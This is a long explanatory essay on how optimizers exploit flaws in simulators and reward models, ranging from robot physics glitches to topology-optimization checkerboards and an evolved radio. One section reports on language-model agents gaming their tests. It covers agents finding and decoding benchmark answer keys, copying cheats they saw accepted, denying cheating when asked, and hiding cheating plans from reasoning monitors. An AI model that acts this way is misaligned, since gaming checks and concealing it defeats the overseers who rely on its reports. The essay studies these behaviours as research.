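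Both times the true score rose, peaked and fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the starting one, so that *d* grows with the amount of optimization. The true score, counted from the starting model, then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

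The constants α and β depend on the imitation's size and training data, and they differ between the two methods. Best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to the starting model's score at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning falls back to that score at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Beyond those points, the optimized model scores worse than the starting model on the true measure.

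For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its square root, *d*, is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Searching 60 times as many answers increases *d* by only about 30%. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

If the errors are normally distributed, selection of lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse, can't by itself explain why the true score peaks. A fixed share of any lead is then error and the rest is real, so the true score should keep rising, only more slowly than the measured one. Gao and colleagues also conclude that either the errors are not normally distributed or the search is reaching answers that the imitation systematically misjudges.

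A larger language model did not over-optimize more. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same *d* and had nearly identical gaps between the imitation's score and the true one. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but their networks learned only from the flawed reward, so a larger network could find tricks that a smaller one couldn't represent. Both language models could already write competent answers, and the amount of optimization may have mattered more than model size.

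*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Smaller models trained this way relied more heavily on crude cues such as answer length, so a weaker learner sometimes exploits the simplest flaw more.

### From a flawed reward to flawed physics

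The formula for *J*_sim − *J*_real in the previous section shows that, for one fixed policy, a wrong prediction of the next state adds to the return exactly as a wrong reward of the same size would. An optimizer that keeps raising a flawed reward after real performance has peaked can therefore do the same in a flawed simulator.

But how much a policy gains from a physics error depends on what it does next. A glitch that throws a robot forward is useless to a policy that then falls over, but very useful if the policy can land and keep running. Training can therefore make an old flaw more valuable without changing the simulator. Contact errors, like the one in PhysX that threw the can, also often depend on thresholds, so sudden drops like those Pan and colleagues saw are more likely than the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues.

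Gao and colleagues could also locate the peak because their 6-billion-parameter model gave them the true score whenever they needed it, with little effort. A robot builder needs hardware trials to measure each point on such a curve. Neither study varied the strength of a search against a flawed physics engine while checking each policy in a more accurate one. That experiment would answer the question for robots.

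### Finding a flaw and using it

Language-model agents add a different kind of strength. They repair programs or solve security puzzles on a computer, and an automatic check, such as a test suite, decides whether they succeeded. A way to pass the check without doing the task corresponds to a simulator flaw. Researchers call using one *reward hacking*, and many simply call it cheating. It takes two steps:

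$$P(\text{cheat})=P(\text{find a flaw})\times P(\text{use it}\mid\text{found})$$

The Half Cheetah planner used whatever raised the score, because nothing in it represented the designers' intentions. A language model can often recognize that a shortcut is not what the user wanted, and its training can make it more or less likely to take one. Suppose an older model finds a flaw in 10% of runs and uses it 80% of the time, and a newer one finds a flaw in 60% of runs but uses it 5% of the time. The newer model cheats in 3% of runs, compared with 8% for the older one. If something then raised the newer model's rate of using the flaws it finds to 80%, it would cheat in 48% of runs.

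Weak models struggle to find exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Llama models were poor at finding them even when asked, and reinforcement learning taught models to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Stronger models find flaws when asked. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task.

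Some models find exploits without being asked, and outside knowledge helps them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic documented in March 2026. During a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then looked online for the answer key and tried to decode it. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. A policy trained from scratch in a simulator doesn't know who built the simulator or how.

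Willingness to exploit, the second factor, can change while ability stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Part of this rise could come from ability, since seeing a cheat also teaches the agent how to do it, but two further results point to willingness. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, from accepted to rejected, fewer agents copied it, though most still did. Vaid also tested agents on a new problem with no cheat on record to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

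### Cheating rates across model generations

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Among the comparisons Rogero collects, one by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. A third comparison, on long coding projects, found that more capable models cheated less. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model the group had run in the same setup.

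Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, so a fixed set of tasks gives it fewer reasons to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones.

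Reinforcement learning raises the rate of exploitation. Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with much more of this training, exploited more than DeepSeek-V3 did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a substantial increase from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. As with the simulated robot that returned to its glitch, if a cheat passes the check during training, training makes the cheat more likely.

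Newer models respond better to instructions. Rogero reports that in METR's 2025 tests, the cheating rate was 80% after a plain request not to cheat and 95% after a request to use only methods the designer intended. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions on security tasks, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, provides a cleaner comparison between Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6. The tasks were impossible, so every success was a cheat, and neither model could reduce its need to cheat by being better at the work.

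| Tasks | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer use | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer use | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, and the difference was largest when it had instructions to follow.

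The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched on December 1, 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models, and each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more scores and details.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
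|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models in this table are near the top, so greater capability does not always bring more cheating. One developer's score also improved from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The scores are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. They also cover more than exploitation of faulty checks. For example, Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent that has to free up disk space deletes a large file that another team is still using.

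Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, so the newest models may have cheated rarely partly because they could complete the tasks without cheating. The test also can't distinguish a model that would never cheat from one that behaves well when it suspects a test, and Opus 4.6 had already identified its benchmark. Cheating rates were not low in every 2026 test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a British government test had cheated on security tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

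Training can teach a model to decline to cheat, but developers have to detect cheating in order to discourage it, and an optimizer can exploit the detector too. Rogero describes experiments in which developers penalized models when their written reasoning included a plan to cheat. The models learned to leave out the plan and kept cheating.

A developer who runs many attempts can also end up with a cheat from a model that rarely cheats. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts, independently each time, and the developer runs 100 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one attempt is a cheat is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If cheats outscore honest work, the developer will keep a cheat in more than half of such searches. If the model cheats in 14.1% of attempts, five attempts are enough to raise the chance above 50%.

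## Does a more accurate simulator shrink the problem or move it?

Designers who catch an optimizer exploiting a flaw usually try to make the simulator more accurate. They can fit better parameter values, compute at a finer resolution, or include more of the physics, and each leaves different errors.

Fitting a simulator to measurements gives better parameter values, such as masses and friction coefficients, but doesn't change the equations. If an equation is wrong, the fitted values may only compensate for the error, as the friction values for the tossed cube probably did.

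Finer resolution, meaning shorter time steps or smaller pieces of material, brings the computed result closer to the exact solution of the equations, which helps only as far as the equations are right. It can also make a coding flaw worse. For example, PhysX detected a false overlap between the can and the basket and removed it in a single time step. An object pushed out this way moves at roughly the depth of the overlap divided by the length of the step, so halving the step doubles the speed.

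Modeling more physics, such as a sagging battery voltage or a worn gear, can correct the simulator's equations. But each addition also brings new code, new parameters to measure and new states for testers to cover.

### When a fix changes the optimizer's choice

The simulation lemma supports the view that accuracy shrinks the problem. With γ = 0.99, its tight bound on the error in a return falls from about half of the maximum to about 1% when the misplaced probability per step falls from 1% to 0.01%. If designers could make the error that small everywhere, no exploit would gain much. But the bound depends on the worst state and action, so halving the average error doesn't improve it if the worst error, say in one contact state, stays the same.

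The case that accuracy only moves the problem starts from what the optimizer does after a fix, which is to take the best exploit that remains. Let *E* be the set of exploits left in the simulator, and let π_honest be the best policy that doesn't depend on a flaw. The fix improves real behaviour only if

$$\max_{\pi\in E}J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\;<\;J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_{\text{honest}})$$

The table shows this test applied to several possible fixes for the glitch that pushes the wedged robot along at a false speed. In the last row, the designers remove the glitch completely, but the simulator has another one that takes 40 steps to reach and gives a reward of 4 per step.

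| Simulator | Honest gait, simulated return | Best exploit, simulated return | Real return of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, false speed 10 | 100 | 818 | 0 |
| False speed cut to 1.3 | 100 | 106 | 0 |
| False speed cut to 1.2 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Glitch removed, another remains | 100 | 268 | 0 |

Cutting the false speed from 10 to 1.3 removes 87% of the error, but the robot's return on a real floor is still 0. Once the false speed drops below about 1.22, the exploit no longer outscores the gait that works on a real floor, and the real return jumps from 0 to 100. A team that measured its progress by the gap between simulated and real returns would see the gap shrink from 818 to 106 while the robot got no better. If ten exploits all outscored the working gait, fixing nine of them might not improve the real return at all. The jump is smaller when an exploit still works a little on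 the real machine.

A more accurate simulator can produce a worse robot. Suppose the false speed is 1.2, so the honest gait returns 100 in simulation, the exploit returns 98, and the optimizer chooses the honest gait. Suppose the simulator also has no battery model, and the honest gait would return only 90 with a real battery. Adding a correct battery model lowers the gait's simulated return to 90. If the false push doesn't draw on the motors, the exploit still returns 98, so the optimizer now chooses it. The simulator is more accurate for the honest gait and no less accurate for the exploit, but the robot's real return has dropped from 90 to zero. Something like this might explain why Singh's fine-tuned ANYmal simulators mostly gave worse policies even though they predicted single steps better, but the penalty on disagreement could also explain it.

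### Agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how one fix changed a simulator's agreement with reality. The simulator, Habitat, models indoor spaces and had hosted a public navigation contest that year. An agent has to reach given coordinates in a building it has never seen, using its camera and its own position. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. A second score, path efficiency, also accounts for how close its route came to the shortest one.

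An agent that walked into a wall in Habitat slid along it, as in many game engines, where sliding makes movement smooth for human players. The trained agents used this to cut corners, but the real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even when that line ran through the wall, so some routes came out shorter than the shortest possible route.

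To compare the two, the researchers put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three arrangements and scanned each arrangement into Habitat. They ran nine trained policies on five routes per arrangement, three times each in simulation and three times each on the robot. The robot runs, half of the 810 total, took about 40 hours. Under settings close to the contest's, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18.

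Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, pairing sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error.

| Agreement between simulation and robot | Contest settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

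This is good evidence that a more accurate simulator shrinks the problem. The nine policies had an average path efficiency of 0.57 on the robot, compared with 0.67 under the contest settings and 0.52 under the best settings, so a clear overestimate became a slight underestimate. Geometric detail also mattered, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned room cut the correlation by 23%. Later work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), kept sliding disabled.

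The size of the gain is less certain. The best settings were chosen from 22 candidates scored on only nine policies, so the optimizer's curse applies to the 0.844. The case against sliding doesn't depend on that number, because the mechanism is clear. The result for random movement error is harder to interpret. Real robots do move imprecisely, and the researchers took their error model from other people's measurements, yet including it made the simulator worse at predicting real performance. They suspect the model didn't match their own conditions.

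Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator used to evaluate the nine policies. They also did not retrain any of the policies in the corrected version, so the experiment doesn't show what an optimizer would have found there. Training with sliding did not always hurt performance. The policy that used only a colour camera and had trained with sliding reached a path efficiency of 0.61 on the robot, while two that had trained without it reached 0.33 and 0.44. Those two had also trained with random movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

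### A simpler simulator that transferred better

Some of the same researchers later asked whether navigation needs physics at all. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for four-legged robots in two kinds of simulator. One computed joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second, and the other had no physics. In the second kind, the policy commanded a velocity once a second, and the program placed the robot where that velocity would take it, or left it in place if it would have hit something.

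They tested the policies on Spot, a commercial robot from Boston Dynamics, in a furnished office lobby that none of the policies had seen. Spot's own controller, whose code is not public, turned the velocity commands into steps. Each row of the table covers 15 real runs. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Near-collisions per run on Spot |
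|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, full physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, full physics | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, no physics | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

The simulator without physics has no joints, feet or contact forces, so a policy can't learn to exploit flaws in them. The policies trained with full physics seemed to depend on the details of their own simulator. A policy for a smaller robot, the A1, succeeded in 49.8% of runs in Habitat and 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the Bullet physics engine.

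Speed accounts for much of the difference, though. Policies in the simple simulator got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the others got about 50 million in seven. The results also don't show exploitation in the strict sense, because the policies trained with full physics were mediocre in simulation too, and those trained in iGibson did better on the robot than in the simulator. The experiment mostly shows that added detail slows training and that a policy can fit itself to details that don't carry over to the robot.

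Leaving out the physics worked because Spot's controller made the simplification nearly true. The researchers measured the remaining gap between Spot's commanded and actual velocity 6,000 times and added errors of that size in training, which raised path efficiency on the robot from 83% to between 88% and 89%. Better parameter values helped in a simulator where added physics had not. Truong and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to walking controllers or dexterous hands, which they think do need high-fidelity simulation because those tasks depend on controlling contact forces.

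### Realism in robot manipulation

Recent work on robot arms mostly supports making simulators more realistic. The arms are controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that more realistic rendering consistently raised real-world success across five tasks. Realistic physics helped less, even though it was compared with a simulator whose gravity, friction and bounciness were set to extreme values. Visual realism therefore apparently matters more than exact forces for these tasks.

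*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real results and found correlations of 0.008, 0.241 and 0.679. To test whether mismatched objects were the cause, the researchers replaced the object in the task where simulation and reality agreed least, putting a banana in a box. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies didn't. They conclude that a simulator's overall realism determines how well it ranks policies.

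Ranking finished policies is easier for a simulator than guiding a search. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores in a learned simulator correlated strongly with real scores on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high. The policies had learned by imitation, and the tests started from situations like those in the simulator's training data. A small constant bias doesn't change how policies rank, but a search favors policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it difficult to improve real performance by optimizing a simulated score.

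### Checkerboards that nobody could build

Structural engineers ran into the same problem in the 1990s, in a setting simple enough to calculate. In topology optimization, a program places a limited amount of material so that a part bends as little as possible under its load. It divides the available space into small squares, called elements, and gives each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A finite element simulation computes how the part deforms, and the optimizer moves material to make it stiffer.

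Designers generally don't want to manufacture half-dense material, so a popular method makes it inefficient by giving an element of density ρ only ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material, with *p* greater than 1. At *p* = 3, an element with half the density has an eighth of the stiffness.

Optimizers kept filling parts of their designs with solid and empty squares in a checkerboard pattern. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, attribute the pattern to bad numerical modelling, though researchers at first took it for some kind of ideal microstructure. They cite a 1995 calculation by Díaz and Sigmund, who found that the simulated stiffness of a checkerboard was artificially high compared with that of evenly spread material.

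The error comes from the simplest kind of element, which tracks movement only at its four corners and interpolates in between. Two solid squares that meet diagonally share a corner, so the simulation treats them as firmly joined there. Now stretch the whole checkerboard evenly. The two squares pull on their shared corner with equal and opposite forces, the corner is in balance, and nothing in the simulated pattern gives way. Half the squares are solid, so the checkerboard comes out exactly half as stiff as solid material:

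$$\frac{\text{checkerboard}}{\text{solid}}=\frac12,\qquad \frac{\text{same material, evenly spread}}{\text{solid}}=\Big(\frac12\Big)^{3}=\frac18$$

The optimizer builds checkerboards because the simulator gives them four times the stiffness for the same material. Real squares that touch only at their corners could carry almost no load.

The size of the squares doesn't appear in this calculation, so a finer mesh of the same elements allows a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness. Elements with eight or nine nodes, which can also bend along their edges, mostly prevent the pattern but take much more computing time. Under the ρᵖ rule, they work only if *p* is small enough, and in one example the limit was 2.29. At that value, evenly spread material has 0.5^2.29, or about 20%, of the stiffness of solid material. If that is the break-even point, the better elements still give the checkerboard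 about 20% of solid stiffness. This is less than the 25% that evenly spread material gets at *p* = 2 but more than the 12.5% it gets at *p* = 3, so the same remaining error is harmless in the first case and exploitable in the second.

Refining the mesh also causes a separate difficulty. Sigmund and Petersson show the same beam designed with 600 elements and with 5,400, and the finer mesh gives a different, much more intricate structure. For a fixed amount of material, more and smaller holes generally make a part stiffer, so the ideal problem has no best design, and each refinement lets the optimizer add finer holes. This happens because the engineers set no limit on how intricate a part may be, not because the simulation is wrong.

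The reliable cure is to add such a limit, for example a cap on the total length of all the edges in the design. Mathematicians have proved that a best design then exists, and engineers can make any checkerboards as weak as they like by refining the mesh. A finer mesh therefore solves the problem only after designers have narrowed the set of designs that the optimizer can reach.

Engineers also used quicker remedies. One filter averages the optimizer's signals over each element and its eight neighbours. This removes checkerboards very effectively, but there is no proof that the result is close to any true optimum. Sigmund and Petersson warn that with such methods "one simply produces pictures that people want to see". Many commercial programs automatically smoothed the final image, which hides the checkerboard but leaves the false stiffness in the calculation.

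### Tuning the simulator on real results

Checkerboards show that designers need accuracy in particular places, and general measures of accuracy don't identify those places. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly but gives every policy its correct return. Predicting the static would use up capacity without making the returns more accurate.

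Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, argue that accuracy and variety are only proxies for what designers want, which is a policy that does well in reality. They state the exact requirement. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. If each version of the task has a single best policy, the simulator produces the policy that is best in reality exactly when

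$$\arg\max_a Q^*_{\text{sim}}(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*_{\text{real}}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The simulator can be wrong about everything else as long as the best action in it is also the best action in the real world. When the world is partly random, a simulator that predicts well can still get the best action wrong. Suppose a robot walks beside a ledge, and each step lands a few centimetres to the left or right of where it aimed. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of those landing points, and a policy trained on it may walk right along the edge. Shifting the prediction toward the ledge makes it less accurate but makes the policy safer.

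Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) propose a method with two loops in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs that policy in reality, works out how a small change in each simulator parameter would change the policy, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the real return. They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter that had to hover at a chosen point. Its true mass was 33 grams, but the training simulator started with half that. With the policy trained in the uncorrected simulator, the quadcopter settled at the wrong point. After tuning, the policy was nearly optimal, although the simulator's mass had settled at a value different from the true one.

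The "real" system in this test was a second copy of the simulator with the correct mass. The test included no contact glitches or missing effects and required only a small correction to one number. Continuing to train the policy directly in the "real" copy also closed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning the simulator is the better use of real trials. Changing the mass can't stop a ramp from sliding through a wall, and Anand and colleagues note that their method can't succeed if no setting of the parameters produces the right policy. They also note that it finds only local improvements and needs heavy computation.

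A simulator tuned this way is also accurate for only one purpose. A quadcopter model with the wrong mass may be fine for hovering but misleading for sharp turns. Because each adjustment changes the policy, earlier real trials become less and less informative about the current one. Kadian and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their nine policies fixed, so they could compare every setting with the same 405 real runs.

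Designers can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that runs a few trials both in simulation and on hardware, estimates the simulator's bias from the differences, and uses that estimate to correct a large number of simulated trials. The method gives a valid confidence interval for real performance with 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone. This modest saving suggests that much of the evidence still has to come from the real robot.

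### A search with no simulator

The most accurate test uses no simulator and scores every candidate on real hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which an evolutionary algorithm designed circuits by setting the switches on a board that could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. Each candidate ran as a physical circuit, so there was no simulation error.

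The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the pace of an oscillator with a capacitor, and the board had none. Layzell had found that rewarding only the right wave gave evolution nothing to start from, because a random circuit almost never oscillates. He therefore also rewarded any output, even noise:

$$\text{score}=a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big)$$

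Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 0.1 milliseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness, and *k* is a constant. A circuit with an output frequency of 60 cycles per second or below scored only *a*, so that it would not be credited as an oscillator for picking up the 50-cycle-per-second hum of the British mains.

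Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. It was hard to establish how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits didn't oscillate when the researchers simulated them with all the stray capacitance they expected, so the real ones must have relied on something the simulation left out.

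Some of the circuits met the goal only in the laboratory conditions in which they had evolved. In earlier experiments, a few had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because the current needed a path through it. Other oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Other circuits scored well without oscillating, because they had become radio receivers. The copper tracks on the board, connected to an open switch, acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of sampling, so the circuits earned points for both strength and steadiness. The lower limit on frequency excluded the mains signal but not the signals from the computers, which the researchers hadn't thought of.

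Even with exact physics, evolution could exploit the measurement, which was brief and couldn't distinguish a wave the circuit made from one it received. Bird and Layzell discovered the fault by viewing the output on an oscilloscope, where the signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. The oscilloscope wasn't used in scoring, so evolution had never selected circuits for how their signals looked on it.

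## Can designers find the flaws first, or keep the optimizer away from them?

An optimizer finds flaws by searching, so designers can run their own search first and fix the flaws it finds. Nobody can measure the real outcome of every simulated situation, so designers need another way to recognize a wrong prediction.

### Bug hunting in physics engines

Programmers often test software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) fuzzed four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Besides predicting motion, these engines compute gradients, the rates at which the final state changes when the starting state changes slightly. Many optimizers follow those gradients.

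A physics engine rarely crashes when it is wrong, so the tool uses a law of physics as its check. Without friction or chaos, two different starting states under the same forces can't lead to the same final state. The tool takes a starting state, shifts it slightly, and uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shift so that both runs end in the same state. In a correct engine, the shift shrinks to zero. The gradients are wrong if the runs never reach the same final state, and the predicted motion is wrong if they reach it from different starting states.

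Friction breaks this rule because two boxes pushed from different places can slide to rest at the same spot. The tool therefore can't check friction, which the simulators in the cube-tossing study had trouble reproducing.

The tool also needs starting states that are physically possible. When Xiao and colleagues set a robot arm's joints at random, over 70% of the poses were plainly impossible, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Brax simulated such a pose without any warning. The researchers solved this by starting from a valid pose, applying random forces, and collecting the states along the way.

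They ran 10,000 tests in each of eight settings, and 5,932 of the 80,000 tests exposed an error. The errors in 341 of these had no clear pattern, so they may be false alarms. Even balls bouncing between walls gave 1,183 errors in Brax and 1,128 in Taichi. With the developers' help, the researchers traced seven bugs, and the developers had fixed two by publication.

A policy could earn reward by exploiting some of these bugs. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied the force of each collision twice, so speeds changed by twice the correct amount. A robot rewarded for batting a ball far could gain from arranging such a collision. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, although objects can touch at any moment within it. One user had already complained that this led to poor training results, and the developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing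 most simulators".

Other bugs affected only the gradients. In the Brax ball scene, 145 tests gave a wrong position, but 669 gave a gradient pointing the wrong way. A wrong gradient slows training or steers it in the wrong direction, but it doesn't make a bad policy score well.

The tool prioritizes starting states far from any that have already passed. Testing in this order typically found 30% to 40% more errors than a random order, and 195% more in the best case. The gains were largest for the ball scenes in Brax and Nimble, where some errors appear only when several objects collide at the same moment.

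Comparing engines with one another would be a simpler check, but Xiao and colleagues found it unreliable. Two engines can disagree when neither has a bug, because they may use different but equally reasonable equations for a soft material, or different time-stepping methods.

### Learning agents as testers

Designers can also use a learning agent as a tester. It plays far longer than a human and concentrates on flaws that raise its score, because it repeats whatever is rewarded. The hide-and-seek agents and the Q\*bert network found flaws this way without being intended as testers, but people had to watch them play to notice the flaws.

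Detecting physics failures in video automatically is difficult. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several automatic methods on 500 clips of physics failures in games, such as a police car hovering above a street, and 500 normal clips. They took most of the failure clips from YouTube and Reddit, and note that many such failures go undetected until players encounter them. The best method classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If it were wrong equally often on both kinds of clip, it would raise about 3,080 false alarms in 10,000 clips of normal play.

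A learning agent's score can help narrow the search. A designer who knows roughly how much good play can earn could review only the runs that score higher. This would have caught the million points in Q\*bert, but not an exploit that adds 5% to the score.

### Stress-testing an aircraft warning system

A search can also look for failures in a finished controller. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) for prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

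Their simulator draws each pilot's maneuvers at random from a model based on US radar records. Ordinary testing runs the simulator many times and counts the failures. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the random draws instead. Its reward has three parts:

- a bonus if the aircraft nearly collide
- a penalty equal to their closest distance if they don't
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen draw, which favours likely events over freak ones

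The search needs no access to the warning system's code, which the researchers had only as a compiled program.

The search produced a near-collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb while already below the other aircraft. A reversal of the instruction came too late.

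Random testing also finds near-collisions, at a rate of about one in 5,700 encounters for a later prototype. The search needed far fewer encounters to find them and gave a relatively likely sequence of events for each, which the researchers reported to the development team. When a search found nothing, as in the other 82 encounters, nobody could tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

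The search also exploited its own simulator. In several near-collisions, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction and obeyed only after the response delay. Pilots don't normally do this, but the pilot model allowed it. A failure found in simulation therefore needs to be checked against reality, just as a success does.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side on the same random inputs, one with ACAS X and one with the older system it was to replace. They rewarded the search for making one system fail while the other did not. Designers could similarly run one policy in two physics engines and search for situations where the results differ most, although the search would also flag legitimate differences between the engines.

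### Does training, inspecting and patching converge?

Most teams use a simpler loop. They train a policy, look at what it does, fix any exploit they see, and train again, as the hide-and-seek designers did.

Suppose the simulator starts with *K* flaws that the optimizer can exploit, each patch removes one, and each patch introduces *m* new ones on average. The expected number of patches is

$$K\,(1+m+m^2+\dots)=\frac{K}{1-m}\qquad\text{if } m<1$$

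With ten flaws and *m* = 0.2, the team should expect to make 12.5 patches. With *m* = 0.9 it should expect 100, and with *m* of 1 or more the expected number is infinite. Nobody seems to have measured *m* for a simulator. It is probably above zero, since the hide-and-seek designers added a wall at the edge of the play area as a patch, and the agents learned to push ramps through it.

The loop also ends too early if nobody recognizes an exploit, or if the optimizer is too weak to find the ones that remain. Researchers had used Half Cheetah for years before better-tuned planning produced the cartwheel. A team that stops when its own optimizer finds no more exploits has tested the simulator only against that optimizer.

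Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, and testers can borrow one of their tools, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a team runs *n* independent searches and *f*₁ different exploits appear in exactly one of them. Then

$$P(\text{the next search finds a new exploit})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

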